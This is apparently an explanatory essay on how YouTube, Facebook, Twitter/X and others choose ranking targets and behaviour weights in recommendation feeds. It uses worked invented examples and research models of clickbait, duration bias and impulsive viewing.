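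Real users differ, and how much they differ affects the result. In a version of the model about watch time, with two kinds of user, Immorlica and colleagues found that engagement ranking could beat random recommendation when the two kinds had fairly similar tolerance for tricks, but could lose to it when their tolerance was far apart. With many groups that differ widely, engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator can realistically win only a small group and so puts in little effort.

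For clickbait, the model's weakest assumption is that users know what an item is worth to them before they consume it, because clickbait works on people who don't know. The model fits people who have used a site long enough to know how far to trust its titles, and it probably understates the harm to someone who keeps being misled. It also compares ranking by engagement with ranking by quality, which no platform can observe directly. Its results show what could happen under these incentives, but they don't show that users of any actual site would be better off with a lottery.

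### YouTube's change in 2012

On 12 March 2012, YouTube announced that it would stop choosing suggested videos by clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the old method to recommending a television programme because many people had briefly flipped to its channel. The new target was watch time. YouTube explained that August that the system now favoured videos that increased the total time a viewer would spend on the site, counting both the next video and those watched after it. In October YouTube began ranking search results this way too. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012), hits and likes had been the main factors until then.

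Views fell sharply. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* describes how Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, alternated between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and watching for longer. He and his colleagues had reasoned that a viewer who stays with a video is probably getting more value from it than one who leaves.

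Published figures for the effect differ. Business Insider reports that average watch time reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* gives a much smaller rise, from 3.39 minutes per video in January to 3.95. Softpedia also reports that total time on the site had fallen along with views, whereas YouTube said total watch time rose immediately. YouTube had better data but also a reason to favour a positive result. In all three accounts, people were opening fewer videos or staying longer with each one.

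YouTube took the extra watching as a sign that viewers were happier, and noted that it also created more chances to earn revenue. Watch time is a better proxy for satisfaction than clicks because the viewer decides whether to stay after seeing some of the video. In the tennis example, watch time would count heavily against the teasing title. But when a company starts optimising watch time, a rise in watch time mostly shows that the optimisation worked. The rise would have happened whether viewers were more satisfied or merely found it harder to stop.

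### Turning a click model into a watch-time model

YouTube's 2016 network ended in a logistic regression, a method designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Covington and colleagues made a small change to the training, which they called weighted logistic regression, so that it could estimate minutes watched.

To see how it works, take N impressions with identical features, k of which led to a click. Under the ordinary update rule, each click pushes the prediction up in proportion to 1 − p and each non-click pushes it down in proportion to p. Training settles where the pushes balance:

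k(1 − p) = (N − k)p

so the odds are p/(1 − p) = k/(N − k)

Now let each click count as many times as the minutes T that the user then watched, while each non-click still counts once. Writing ΣT for the total minutes watched, the balance becomes:

ΣT(1 − p) = (N − k)p

so the odds are p/(1 − p) = ΣT/(N − k)

When clicks are rare, N − k is close to N, so the odds, ΣT/(N − k), are close to the average watch time per impression, ΣT/N. The site therefore ranks videos using the odds, exp(z), as its estimate of watch time, without converting z into a probability. T is a weight on a training example, not on a feature or a behaviour, and sets how strongly that example corrects the feature weights.

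Two videos with 1,000 impressions each show the difference (invented numbers):

| | Clicks | Minutes per click | Click-through rate | Weighted odds | Actual minutes per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 100 | 1 | 10% | 100/900 = 0.111 | 0.10 |
| Video B | 40 | 6 | 4% | 240/960 = 0.25 | 0.24 |

A click model puts A first. The watch-time model puts B first, by a wide margin, and its estimates are close to the truth.

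The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common. If c is the click-through rate, the odds are too high by a factor of 1/(1 − c). *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post that works through the derivation, tests this on simulated data. With clicks on 0.1 percent of impressions, the model's estimate was within about 0.1 percent of the true average. With clicks on half of them, the estimate was 12.6 and the true average was 6.3.

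This error can also change the ranking. It is larger for videos with higher click-through rates, so it brings back some of the earlier bias towards clicks. Suppose 50 percent of impressions of one video lead to a one-minute watch, and 10 percent of impressions of another lead to a six-minute watch. The second earns more time per impression, 0.6 minutes against 0.5. With 1,000 impressions of each, however, the weighted odds are 500/500 = 1 for the first and 600/900 = 0.67 for the second, so the model wrongly ranks the first video higher.

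The same problem arises if engineers train only on pages where someone clicked, because clicks are then far more common in the training data than on the site. They can correct for it by reweighting the rows. In apps that play one short video after another, the user doesn't choose from a page of thumbnails, so there may be no rare click to use. According to the blog post, some of these platforms have adapted the method by using another rare event, such as the user watching for longer than a certain time.

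Other companies have looked for models that fit the data better. Watch time per impression is usually zero and occasionally very large. Shaped's *Optimizing Video Recommendation Systems* reports that Tubi, a streaming service, gained 0.15 percent in watch time by replacing a weighted click model with Tweedie regression, which is designed for such data. Shaped's enthusiasm for the result calls for some caution because the company sells recommendation software, and the gain is small in any case.

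Some academic work describes YouTube's target wrongly. *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden* (Bisbee, Brown and colleagues, 2022) states that the 2016 paper defines engagement as "clicks per impression" and that the algorithm is meant to recommend the videos a user is most likely to click. But the ranking model in the 2016 paper predicts expected watch time "rather than click probability". The formula that Bisbee and colleagues quote comes from the candidate-generation stage, which predicts which video in the whole catalogue a user will watch next. The mistake doesn't affect their measurements, which come from the recommendations that real users saw. It does affect the explanation, because it would be wrong to blame the 2016 ranker for maximising clicks, a target YouTube had moved away from in 2012.

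### What watch time gets wrong

A system that ranks videos by watch time can place long videos that viewers abandon above short ones they finish, a problem researchers call duration bias. Suppose people click equally often on a 30-second joke and a 20-minute lecture. If everyone who opens the joke watches it to the end and everyone who opens the lecture gives up after two minutes, the lecture still gets four times as much watch time, so the system ranks it higher.

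The bias towards long videos can also grow, as a paper from Kuaishou describes (Zhan, 2022, *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*). A platform that wants more watch time shows more long videos, so they make up more of the log, and a model trained on that log may favour them even more. *DVR* (2022) tested several leading watch-time models on short-video data and found that they tended to exaggerate the effect of length already in the data. The comparison included a deliberately crude recommender that ranked videos from longest to shortest, to show that an evaluation based on raw watch time can reward length alone.

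An obvious response is to stop counting minutes and ask whether the user watched "enough". That only moves the problem to the definition of enough. Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra, in *Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms*, compared definitions using a week of data from ShareChat, an Indian company whose short-video app had 200 million users. The two simplest were a watch of more than 20 seconds and a watch of more than half the video. They can give opposite answers:

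| Example | More than 20 seconds? | More than half the video? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds of a 20-second clip | No | Yes |
| 60 seconds of a 400-second video | Yes | No |

In the ShareChat data, the 20-second rule labelled a larger share of long videos as successes, while the 50 percent rule favoured short ones. Platforms can't easily avoid choosing between these rules by using likes or comments instead, because likes were only about 11 percent as common as successful plays, and comments 0.04 percent.

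Saket and colleagues preferred a label that combined the time watched with its percentile rank among watches of videos of similar length. A model trained on this label found 41.3 percent of the videos that users went on to like, against 39.4 percent for a model trained on the 50 percent rule. It also recommended more politics and news, which tend to come in longer videos. How a watch is defined can therefore change which subjects people see, even if nobody intended that.

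These results come from logged data, not a live test, and the labels that did best correlated only weakly with whether users came back (about 0.12 after seven days). The paper is also inconsistent about its simplest labels. It shows that the 20-second rule favours long videos when used to label the data, but later reports that a threshold label led the trained model to favour short ones. The definition clearly matters, but it is harder to say how far any one definition will shift the recommendations.

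Most of the proposed remedies compare watch times among videos of similar length. *DVR* replaces watch time with "watch-time gain", which compares how long a user watched with the average for videos of similar length. A two-minute stay would then count against a 20-minute lecture if people usually watch videos that long for eight minutes. Zhan and colleagues keep the natural effect of length on watch time, since a good long video holds people for longer, and try to remove only the part that comes from having shown long videos more often. They report that their method substantially raised viewing on Kuaishou.

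Comparing watch times among videos of similar length still can't distinguish between two viewers who both reach the end. One viewer of a 30-second clip may have had enough by then, while another would have watched five more minutes. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) points out that earlier corrections treated all complete plays as equally strong interest, even though the rate of explicit feedback varied among them. It instead estimates how long each user would have watched if the video had been long enough. The method improved accuracy on three datasets and did well in an A/B test, but it relies on estimating a watch time that logs can't record.

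Creators respond to watch time as well. In its August 2012 post, YouTube said that some had been shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others had been lengthening them to collect more minutes. It said neither tactic would reliably work, because it was optimising the whole viewing session and a padded video loses people. That is reasonable advice, but it only covers padding that makes viewers leave. In one version of their model, Immorlica and colleagues let creators make videos "moreish", so that people keep watching after they have stopped getting anything out of them. The equations have nearly the same form as the ones for retweets, and the main results carry over. Changing the target from clicks to watch time changes which tricks work, and the new ones may be harder for a viewer to notice than a misleading title.

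### Facebook and reading time

Facebook had a similar problem, except that the content was usually on someone else's website. In August 2014 it began to consider how long people spent away from Facebook after clicking on a link. El-Arini and Tang argued that people who came straight back probably hadn't found what they wanted. Facebook also considered the number of likes, comments and shares relative to the number of clicks, because a story that many people opened but few responded to was more likely to be clickbait.

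Digiday pointed out that the first test might hurt publishers who deliver news efficiently. Someone who wants the result of a match can get it from two sentences and be back on Facebook in ten seconds, as quickly as someone who feels cheated. Like watch time, reading time favours long articles over short ones that tell readers what they want to know. The second test doesn't fully solve this, because people read a weather forecast in five seconds and rarely comment on it.

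Before April 2016, reading time in Facebook's ranking reflected how earlier readers had behaved. That month, Facebook began predicting it for each user. The ranking now considered how likely someone was to click on an article and then spend time reading it, according to a post by Facebook employees Moshe Blank and Jie Xu, quoted by Nieman Lab. YouTube's weighted regression estimates something similar for videos. Fortune (2016) reported that the change came partly from tests with human reviewers, so Facebook did not rely on logged behaviour alone.

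In August 2016 Facebook announced another change aimed at clickbait, which Fortune described as very similar to the one from 2014. Facebook had been using reading time for two years, but this had evidently not got rid of clickbait.

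## Who decides how much a like, a reply or a share is worth?

Facebook and YouTube tried to reduce clickbait by predicting something more telling than a click. A platform can also predict many behaviours at once, and most large ones now rank by a weighted sum of those predictions:

score = Σ w · P(behaviour)

Here P is the predicted probability of each behaviour and w is its behaviour weight. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, reproduce a version from documents leaked from TikTok:

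score = P(like)·w_like + P(comment)·w_comment + E[playtime]·w_playtime + P(play)·w_play

The third term uses the expected playing time, since a prediction in the sum doesn't have to be a probability.

A model can learn the probabilities from the log, but not the weights, because the log doesn't record how many likes a reply is worth. Employees from both product and engineering teams usually choose the weights. Milli and colleagues report that these employees rely on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. TikTok has said that it weights behaviours by "their value to a user", but someone still has to estimate that value.

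Only the ratios between the weights affect the order of posts. If a platform multiplies every weight by ten, every score changes by the same factor and the order stays the same. We therefore can't interpret a weight of 0.5 for a like without knowing the weights of other actions, such as a reply.

Staff can compare weights with an A/B test, but they usually still have to decide which result they prefer. Suppose a platform doubles the weight of a reply for 1 percent of its users, who then write 4 percent more replies and spend 1 percent less time on the site (invented numbers). Whether the extra replies are worth the lost time depends on what the company wants the site to be. Staff also can't test every combination of weights, since ten behaviours with five possible weights each give nearly ten million combinations.

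Some companies use software to search for good weights. Wu and colleagues mention Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results from weights already tried to choose which to try next. But someone has to tell the software which measure to maximise, so people still make the main decision.

### YouTube's engagement and satisfaction targets

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranker that predicted two groups of behaviours: engagement, which included clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, which included likes, dismissals and the ratings that some users gave to recommendations. The team wanted both groups because no single behaviour shows how useful a video was. People click on videos they turn out not to like, and they can only rate videos they have already opened.

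Using one network for all these predictions saves computation, but the corrections that improve the predictions of clicks can make the predictions of likes worse, especially if the two behaviours are only loosely related. The YouTube team dealt with this by putting several smaller networks, called experts, inside the large one. Each behaviour has its own gate, which mixes the outputs of the experts:

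mixture = g₁f₁ + g₂f₂ + … + gₙfₙ

Each f is the output of one expert. The g's are weights that add up to 1, and they differ between behaviours. They are learned in training, so no engineer decides which expert should handle likes. In the trained system, the satisfaction predictions tended to rely heavily on a few experts, while some of the engagement predictions shared several experts.

The team tested the design on live traffic against an ordinary shared network that needed 3.7 million multiplications:

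| Network | Multiplications | Time spent watching recommended videos | Survey ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger shared network | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| 4 experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| 8 experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

Better predictions increased both watching time and survey ratings, and adding expert networks helped more than adding computation alone. But the experiments compared networks, so we can't tell from them whether YouTube had chosen good weights.

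YouTube combined the predictions by what Zhao and colleagues call "weighted multiplication", with weights that staff tuned by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction. They don't spell out the formula, but a simple version would raise each prediction to the power of its weight:

score = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₖ^wₖ

Multiplying predictions instead of adding them can change how a video ranks when it does well on one measure and badly on another. In an invented example, one video has an expected watch time of 20 minutes and a like probability of 0.001, and another has 5 minutes and 0.02. In a sum with a weight of 1 for a minute and 100 for a like, the first video wins by 20.1 to 7. In a product with both weights at 1, the second wins by 0.1 to 0.02, because a factor close to zero pulls down the whole score. Staff who choose between adding and multiplying therefore also decide how far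 a long watch can make up for a low chance of a like.

### Facebook's reactions and the 2018 change

When Facebook added emoji reactions such as "love", "wow" and "angry", it gave each five times the weight of a like. Milli and colleagues take this from leaked internal documents that the Washington Post reported on in 2021.

A like had a weight of 1, while an angry face and a heart each had a weight of 5. Suppose a user has a 4 percent chance of liking one post and almost no chance of reacting to it in any other way. She has a 1 percent chance of liking a second post and a 1 percent chance of giving it an angry face. The first post scores 0.04 and the second scores 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. The second ranks higher, even though she is half as likely to respond to it and as likely to be angry as pleased.

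Facebook's internal evidence linked the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content, according to Milli and colleagues. This evidence is stronger than an outside complaint because the company could see how its weights affected the feed. But a leaked document shows what some employees concluded, and it may omit evidence their colleagues would have cited against them.

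In 2018 Facebook changed its weights as part of a move to a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", which favoured exchanges between people over passive reading. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, warned the company that the change was helping divisive posts spread, which encouraged people to make more of them. Another leaked document described research in the EU in which political parties felt the change had "forced them to skew negative in their communications". The document added that this had led them into more extreme policy positions.

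BuzzFeed and the parties both had a stake in this. BuzzFeed depended on traffic, and a party that already wanted to attack its opponents might be glad to blame Facebook for it. The document also records how the parties felt, not a measured change in what they posted. Still, the parties had good reason to watch which of their posts did well, and their account fits the incentives. If angry posts attract more comments and reactions, a formula that rewards comments and reactions will favour angry posts, whatever its designers intended.

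The fivefold weight and the 2018 change were separate decisions, although accounts of Facebook often treat them as one. According to the reporting that Milli and colleagues use, the relative weights of the like and the five emoji reactions stayed the same until 2018. Complaints about the 2018 change are therefore poor evidence about the effect of the original weights.

### The weights Twitter published in 2023

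Facebook's weights became public through leaks, but Twitter published its own in 2023 when it released parts of its recommendation code. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from a research centre at New York University, credits Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, with finding the formula in a readme file. He described the weights relative to that of a retweet. landian.news' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the negative ones:

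| Predicted behaviour | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Reply | 27 |
| Reply that the post's author then responds to | 75 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

These numbers may come from different versions of the file. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that Twitter had already updated the file once since the release.

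In an invented example, a user has a 5 percent chance of liking post A and a 0.2 percent chance of replying to it. She has a 1 percent chance of liking post B and a 2 percent chance of replying to it.

A: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 27 = 0.079

B: 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 27 = 0.545

Post B scores almost seven times as high, although she is five times as likely to like post A. Halving the weight of a reply to 13.5 would give A a score of 0.052 and B a score of 0.275. B scores higher as long as a reply has a weight of more than about 1.1, a little over twice the weight of a like. Posts that start arguments can do well under such a formula, since people often reply to disagree.

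The negative weights work against this, but only if the model predicts some chance that the user will object. If post B also had a 0.1 percent chance of drawing a report from this user, it would lose 0.369 points and still beat A by 0.176 to 0.079. It would fall behind A only if the chance rose above about 1 in 800. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it lets users improve their feeds by marking what they don't want, but would have preferred more explicit controls.

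A published list of weights goes out of date quickly. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an unofficial guide to Twitter's code, explains that staff could change any weight without deploying new software. One weight could be set anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000. The default in the main code was 0, a placeholder, so anyone who read that code without the separate readme would have learned which actions Twitter predicted but not how much each one counted.

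### X's 2026 ranker

X, as Twitter is now called, published the code for a newer system in January 2026 and updated it in May. In the description accompanying the update, X (2026) claims to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature". A transformer uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict what she will do with each candidate post. The description lists 15 actions, including watching a video, following the author and blocking the author. The last step is still a weighted sum of these predictions, so the value of a reply relative to a like is still an explicit setting. Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

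X's description gives the signs of these weights but not their values. The scoring code quoted in skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* refers to them by names such as FAVORITE_WEIGHT and REPLY_WEIGHT. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated blog post, describes what seems to be a later release that includes the values in a configuration file. The blogger used AI to go through the code, so I would treat the details with some caution until someone else confirms them.

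According to the blog post, the model now makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a link to the post 20, and a report −234. With these weights, post A from the earlier example would score 0.035 and post B 0.105. B would still rank higher, but its score would be three times A's rather than seven times.

The formula multiplies the weights by predicted probabilities and doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. People therefore misread it when they claimed, based on the new numbers, that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). A post with a thousand reports loses points for our user only in proportion to the predicted probability that she will report it too. Those reports could still affect the post in other ways, such as through moderation or when the model next trains on them.

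A large weight doesn't always mean that a behaviour has much influence. The weights reportedly also make up for how rarely people do some things, according to comments in the code. If a user has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.1 percent chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the copied link adds 0.02, although the weight for copying a link is 40 times the weight for a like. Common behaviours can add a lot to the score even with small weights. Each second that the user is likely to spend looking at a post has a weight of 0.004, but if the model's output is in plain seconds, an expected stay of 20 seconds adds 0.08, more than three times what that like adds. To find out what a feed rewards, we would need the typical predictions as well as the weights, and X's list contains only the weights.

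Staff at X also set numbers outside the basic sum. When two people follow each other, the weight of a reply to their original posts rises from 5 to 20. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score, a third keeps 43.75 percent, and the share never falls below 25 percent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 percent, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. These rules could easily change the order of two posts with similar sums.

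### Which weights would serve users best?

Companies have few guidelines for choosing how much weight to give each behaviour. Milli and colleagues tried to derive one from three properties of a behaviour. Value-faithfulness is how well the behaviour separates items the user would say, on reflection, that she values from items she wouldn't. Noise is the error in predicting the behaviour, which tends to be larger when there are few recorded examples of it. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for creators to increase the behaviour without improving their content.

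Their model has one user and two creators, each with one item, and the user would value one item more than the other. For each item and behaviour, the platform has a prediction:

prediction = value + bias + noise + creator's effort

The bias allows for behaviours that don't follow value, such as clicks on a striking thumbnail. The value-faithfulness of behaviour j, VFⱼ, is the average difference between the predictions of j for the better item and for the worse one, before creators try to influence those predictions. The user does well when the better item ranks first.

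Leave the creators' efforts out for now, and write σⱼ² for the variance of the noise in predicting behaviour j. The gap between the two ranking scores then has an average of Σ wⱼVFⱼ and a variance of 2Σ wⱼ²σⱼ², because both items' predictions contain noise. The noise follows a normal distribution, so:

P(better item first) = Φ( Σ wⱼVFⱼ / √(2Σ wⱼ²σⱼ²) )

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. A higher weight on a behaviour increases both the useful gap and the noise. Milli and colleagues prove that the best balance is:

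w* ∝ Σ⁻¹VF

In this formula, Σ is the matrix with the variances on its diagonal. The best weight for a single behaviour is therefore proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by its variance, VFⱼ/σⱼ².

Suppose that clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, and likes have 0.3 and 0.06 (invented numbers). The ratios are 0.1/0.01 = 10 and 0.3/0.06 = 5, so a click should get twice the weight of a like. That seems odd for a behaviour that says a third as much about value. Working out the probabilities for different weights shows why it makes sense:

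| Weight of a click | Weight of a like | Chance that the better item ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 76% |
| 0 | 1 | 81% |
| 1 | 3 | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 1 | 87% |

If the platform could use only one behaviour, it should use likes. When it can use both, a high weight on likes brings in too much noise, and setting the weights in proportion to value-faithfulness (1 for clicks and 3 for likes) does worse than weighting the two equally. At the best weights (2 for clicks and 1 for likes), likes still add more to the average gap between the items (1 × 0.3 = 0.3) than clicks do (2 × 0.1 = 0.2).

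In the model, creators then respond to the weights by putting effort into each behaviour in proportion to its weight divided by the difficulty of manipulating it. Both creators face the same difficulty, so they make the same effort and it cancels out. The user sees the better item as often as before, and the best weights for her don't change. But the creators have wasted their effort, so the best weights for them also favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate. Creators do well when there is very little noise, because a little extra effort can't change the result, and also when there is a great deal, because the ranking becomes random and no one can influence it.

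The conclusion that manipulation doesn't hurt users depends heavily on the assumptions. In this model, effort changes the predictions but not the item. In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, tricks directly reduce an item's value to the user, and a misleading title surely wastes her time even if the rival creator has written one too. The formula for the best weights also assumes that errors in predicting different behaviours are unrelated. But a single network makes most of these predictions from the same data, so it may well overestimate clicks and likes together.

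### A test on 70 million links

To apply the formula, a platform has to measure value-faithfulness, which requires independent evidence of what users value, such as surveys. Milli and colleagues had no surveys, so they used the "love" reaction as a stand-in.

Their data covered about 70 million web links that people had shared on Facebook, with view and reaction totals for different demographic groups. They counted a love reaction as one unit of value and valued every other reaction by its correlation with love. To estimate the noise, they drew 100 resamples from a set of 1,000 links and measured how much the predictions varied. They then calculated weights from each month of 2017 data and used them to rank the next month's links, keeping only those with at least 100,000 views.

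They compared three sets of weights: one from the formula, one based on value-faithfulness alone, and Facebook's own, which gave 1 to a like and 5 to every other reaction. The formula put most weight on love and wow, while value-faithfulness alone favoured love and like. The formula's weights produced the most value. The links that ranked highest under those weights also contained less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from websites that experts rated more highly.

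The win on value over Facebook's weights is unsurprising, because Facebook wasn't trying to maximise resemblance to the love reaction. The comparison with weights based on value-faithfulness alone is more informative. Those weights use the same correlations that define value in this test and would be the best possible if the predictions contained no noise, yet they came second, which supports the claim that platforms should take noise into account. The results on misinformation and quality are also useful because they don't depend on treating love as value.

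No one saw these rankings, however, so the test can't show how users or publishers would have reacted. It also gave everyone the same ranking, unlike a real feed. Love reactions are also a questionable measure of value for news. A reader may value a report on a famine without wanting to put a heart on it, and weights based on love reactions would push such reports down.

### YouTube's Learned Ranking Function

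YouTube has replaced the hand-designed formula with a learned one, which Wu and colleagues call the Learned Ranking Function. It computes the ranking score from the predicted behaviours and some facts about the user and the video. YouTube first used it for suggestions beside a playing video, and later on the homepage and for Shorts.

The method starts from a simple picture of how people read a page. The user looks at the list from the top, and at each video she clicks, leaves the page or moves on to the next one. If what happens afterwards depends only on the video she clicks, the best order comes from ranking every video by:

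score = p_click / (p_click + p_leave) × lift

When she looks at the video, p_click is the probability that she clicks and p_leave is the probability that she leaves. The lift is the satisfaction the system predicts over the following period if she clicks, minus what it predicts if she leaves the page without clicking.

In an invented example, video A has a 10 percent chance of a click, a 10 percent chance of making the user leave and a lift of 2. Video B has a 5 percent chance of a click, a 1 percent chance of making the user leave and a lift of 1.5. A is better on both clicks and lift, but it scores 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) × 2 = 1, while B scores 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) × 1.5 = 1.25. The expected lift of the whole page is 0.10 × 2 + 0.80 × 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.26 with A first, and 0.05 × 1.5 + 0.94 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.263 with B first. B should go first because it rarely drives users away before they reach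 A.

YouTube estimates these quantities with reinforcement learning. The system ranks videos for real users, records what they do on that page and afterwards, updates its estimates and ranks again. It trains on around 1 percent of traffic. Occasionally it moves a randomly chosen candidate to the top of the page, which provides evidence about videos it would otherwise have placed lower.

The lift matters because a user who leaves one page may come back through another. When the team set the value of leaving to zero, the satisfaction credited to suggestions beside the playing video rose by 0.2 percent, but YouTube's main satisfaction measure fell by 0.46 percent. The system was crediting those suggestions with viewing that would have happened anyway. A team responsible for only that page could have mistaken the change for an improvement.

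YouTube also has secondary objectives, and it wants the main one as high as possible without letting the others fall below set levels. The system therefore learns a separate lift for each objective and combines them:

combined lift = lift₁ + w₂·lift₂ + … + wₘ·liftₘ

Software adjusts these weights on long-term objectives during training. It looks for the smallest intervention that keeps the combined lift sufficiently correlated with each secondary reward, using the randomly promoted videos as test data. One change to the network's design moved a secondary objective by 13.15 percent before YouTube introduced this automatic adjustment, and by only 1.46 percent with it.

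An early version of the Learned Ranking Function ranked by click probability times lift and used fixed weights for the secondary objectives. In live tests lasting about a week, it raised the main satisfaction measure by 0.21 percent over the old formula (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38). Adding the possibility that a user leaves the page raised the measure by a further 0.66 percent (0.60 to 0.72). The old formula was a strong baseline because YouTube had already tuned it by Bayesian optimisation. The gains are fairly convincing evidence that the new method is better at raising that measure. The experiments didn't test how well the measure captures users' satisfaction, so they don't establish whether users are better off.

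People at YouTube still decide what counts as satisfaction with a video, which secondary objectives to protect, and how strongly to protect them. The team tuned the settings for these objectives in live experiments, much as staff elsewhere tune the weight of a reply.

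## Can preferences be read from behaviour?

A platform that ranks by predicted clicks, watch time or likes treats what people do as evidence of what they want. Economists call this idea revealed preference, and it goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. The idea is that if someone picks one thing when she could have had another, she prefers the thing she picked. On a video site, it would follow that a viewer who watches for longer is better off.

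Predicting what a viewer will click doesn't require assuming that her clicks show what she values. That assumption matters when someone decides how to use the prediction. Sorting the page by click probability serves her only if she values the things she is likely to click on. A platform could also use the same prediction to keep a tempting video off her page at midnight.

In *Behaviorism Is Not Enough: Better Recommendations through Listening to Users* (2016), Ekstrand and Willemsen object to relying on behaviour alone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan cite that paper in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) for the point that standard models of users leave no room for choices that conflict with what people want. They add that a platform run only for its users' happiness, or a browser plugin written to help them, could make the same mistakes as a platform seeking profit,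 because it would still have little except behaviour to go on.

### What the assumption requires

A past choice is a good guide to the next one only if preferences are stable. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music at work but in the evening wants a singer whose songs would distract her from working. Both choices are sensible, but a system that pools them may play the singer during working hours because those sessions last longer. Recommendations may also change what people like, which is harder to handle than a change of mood.

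Reading preferences from behaviour also requires those preferences to be consistent. Suppose a viewer chooses a documentary over a comedy on Sunday, saving it to watch later in the week, but on Wednesday watches the comedy instead. The two choices rank the films in opposite orders. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence of inconsistent preferences in people's choices of films, groceries and charities, so the problem is not limited to the internet.

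For choices to reveal preferences, people must also know their options. Clickbait fails this test because the viewer doesn't know what she is choosing. She also can't choose a video that the site never shows her, so if she would love chess videos but has never seen one on her page, the log contains no sign of it.

Finally, the choice must be free of impulse. A viewer may watch short videos until one in the morning and wish the next day that she had watched only three. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that she wants more, when she hopes he will move the bowl away. If she had emptied the salad bowl, he would probably be right to refill it. The guest's reflective preference is what she would say she values when she thinks about it, and with the crisps it differs from what she does.

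### A viewer with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues turn this comparison into a model of someone who watches items one after another. She has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. In the model, her real preferences are those of the reflective self.

Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which the paper calls moreishness. When it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. While the reflective self is interested, it gets an average value v from each item, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could have been doing.

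A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, she is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one gives her v − W. In the second, she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to appeal to her impulsive self. On average she watches p/(1 − p) more items in this phase, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

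utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the site at all, knowing what the impulsive self will do there. If the second formula is negative, the user stays away, and her engagement and utility are both zero.

Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and let the platform make its content more moreish without improving it:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
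|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As moreishness rises, the user's engagement triples while her utility falls to zero, and then she stops visiting. A platform that measured only the length of visits would see steady improvement and then a sudden collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why people who announce they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users. If the platform set moreishness to maximise engagement, it would choose 0.8, where she gets no more from visiting than from staying away.

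The platform can also lengthen visits by holding her interest. With p = 0, raising q from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the average visit from two items to four and doubles her utility from 4 to 8. Raising p from 0 to two-thirds while keeping q at 0.5 would also lengthen the average visit to four items, but her utility would fall from 4 to 2. An A/B test that measured only the length of visits would give the same result for both changes.

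Moreishness isn't always bad, because the videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be the most enjoyable. Suppose v = 3 + p, so that each item gets better as it gets more moreish, and keep the other numbers the same. Utility rises from 4 to a peak of about 4.2 at p = 0.29, when visits last 2.4 items, and then falls. Engagement keeps rising until p = 0.85, when visits last 7.7 items and utility is zero. A platform that pursued engagement would therefore help its user only up to p = 0.29.

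### When longer visits do mean happier users

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that maximises engagement can be worse for the user than other available content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold her interest for longer while giving her less value per item, as when a site offers a long series of instructional videos to someone who needed one short video.

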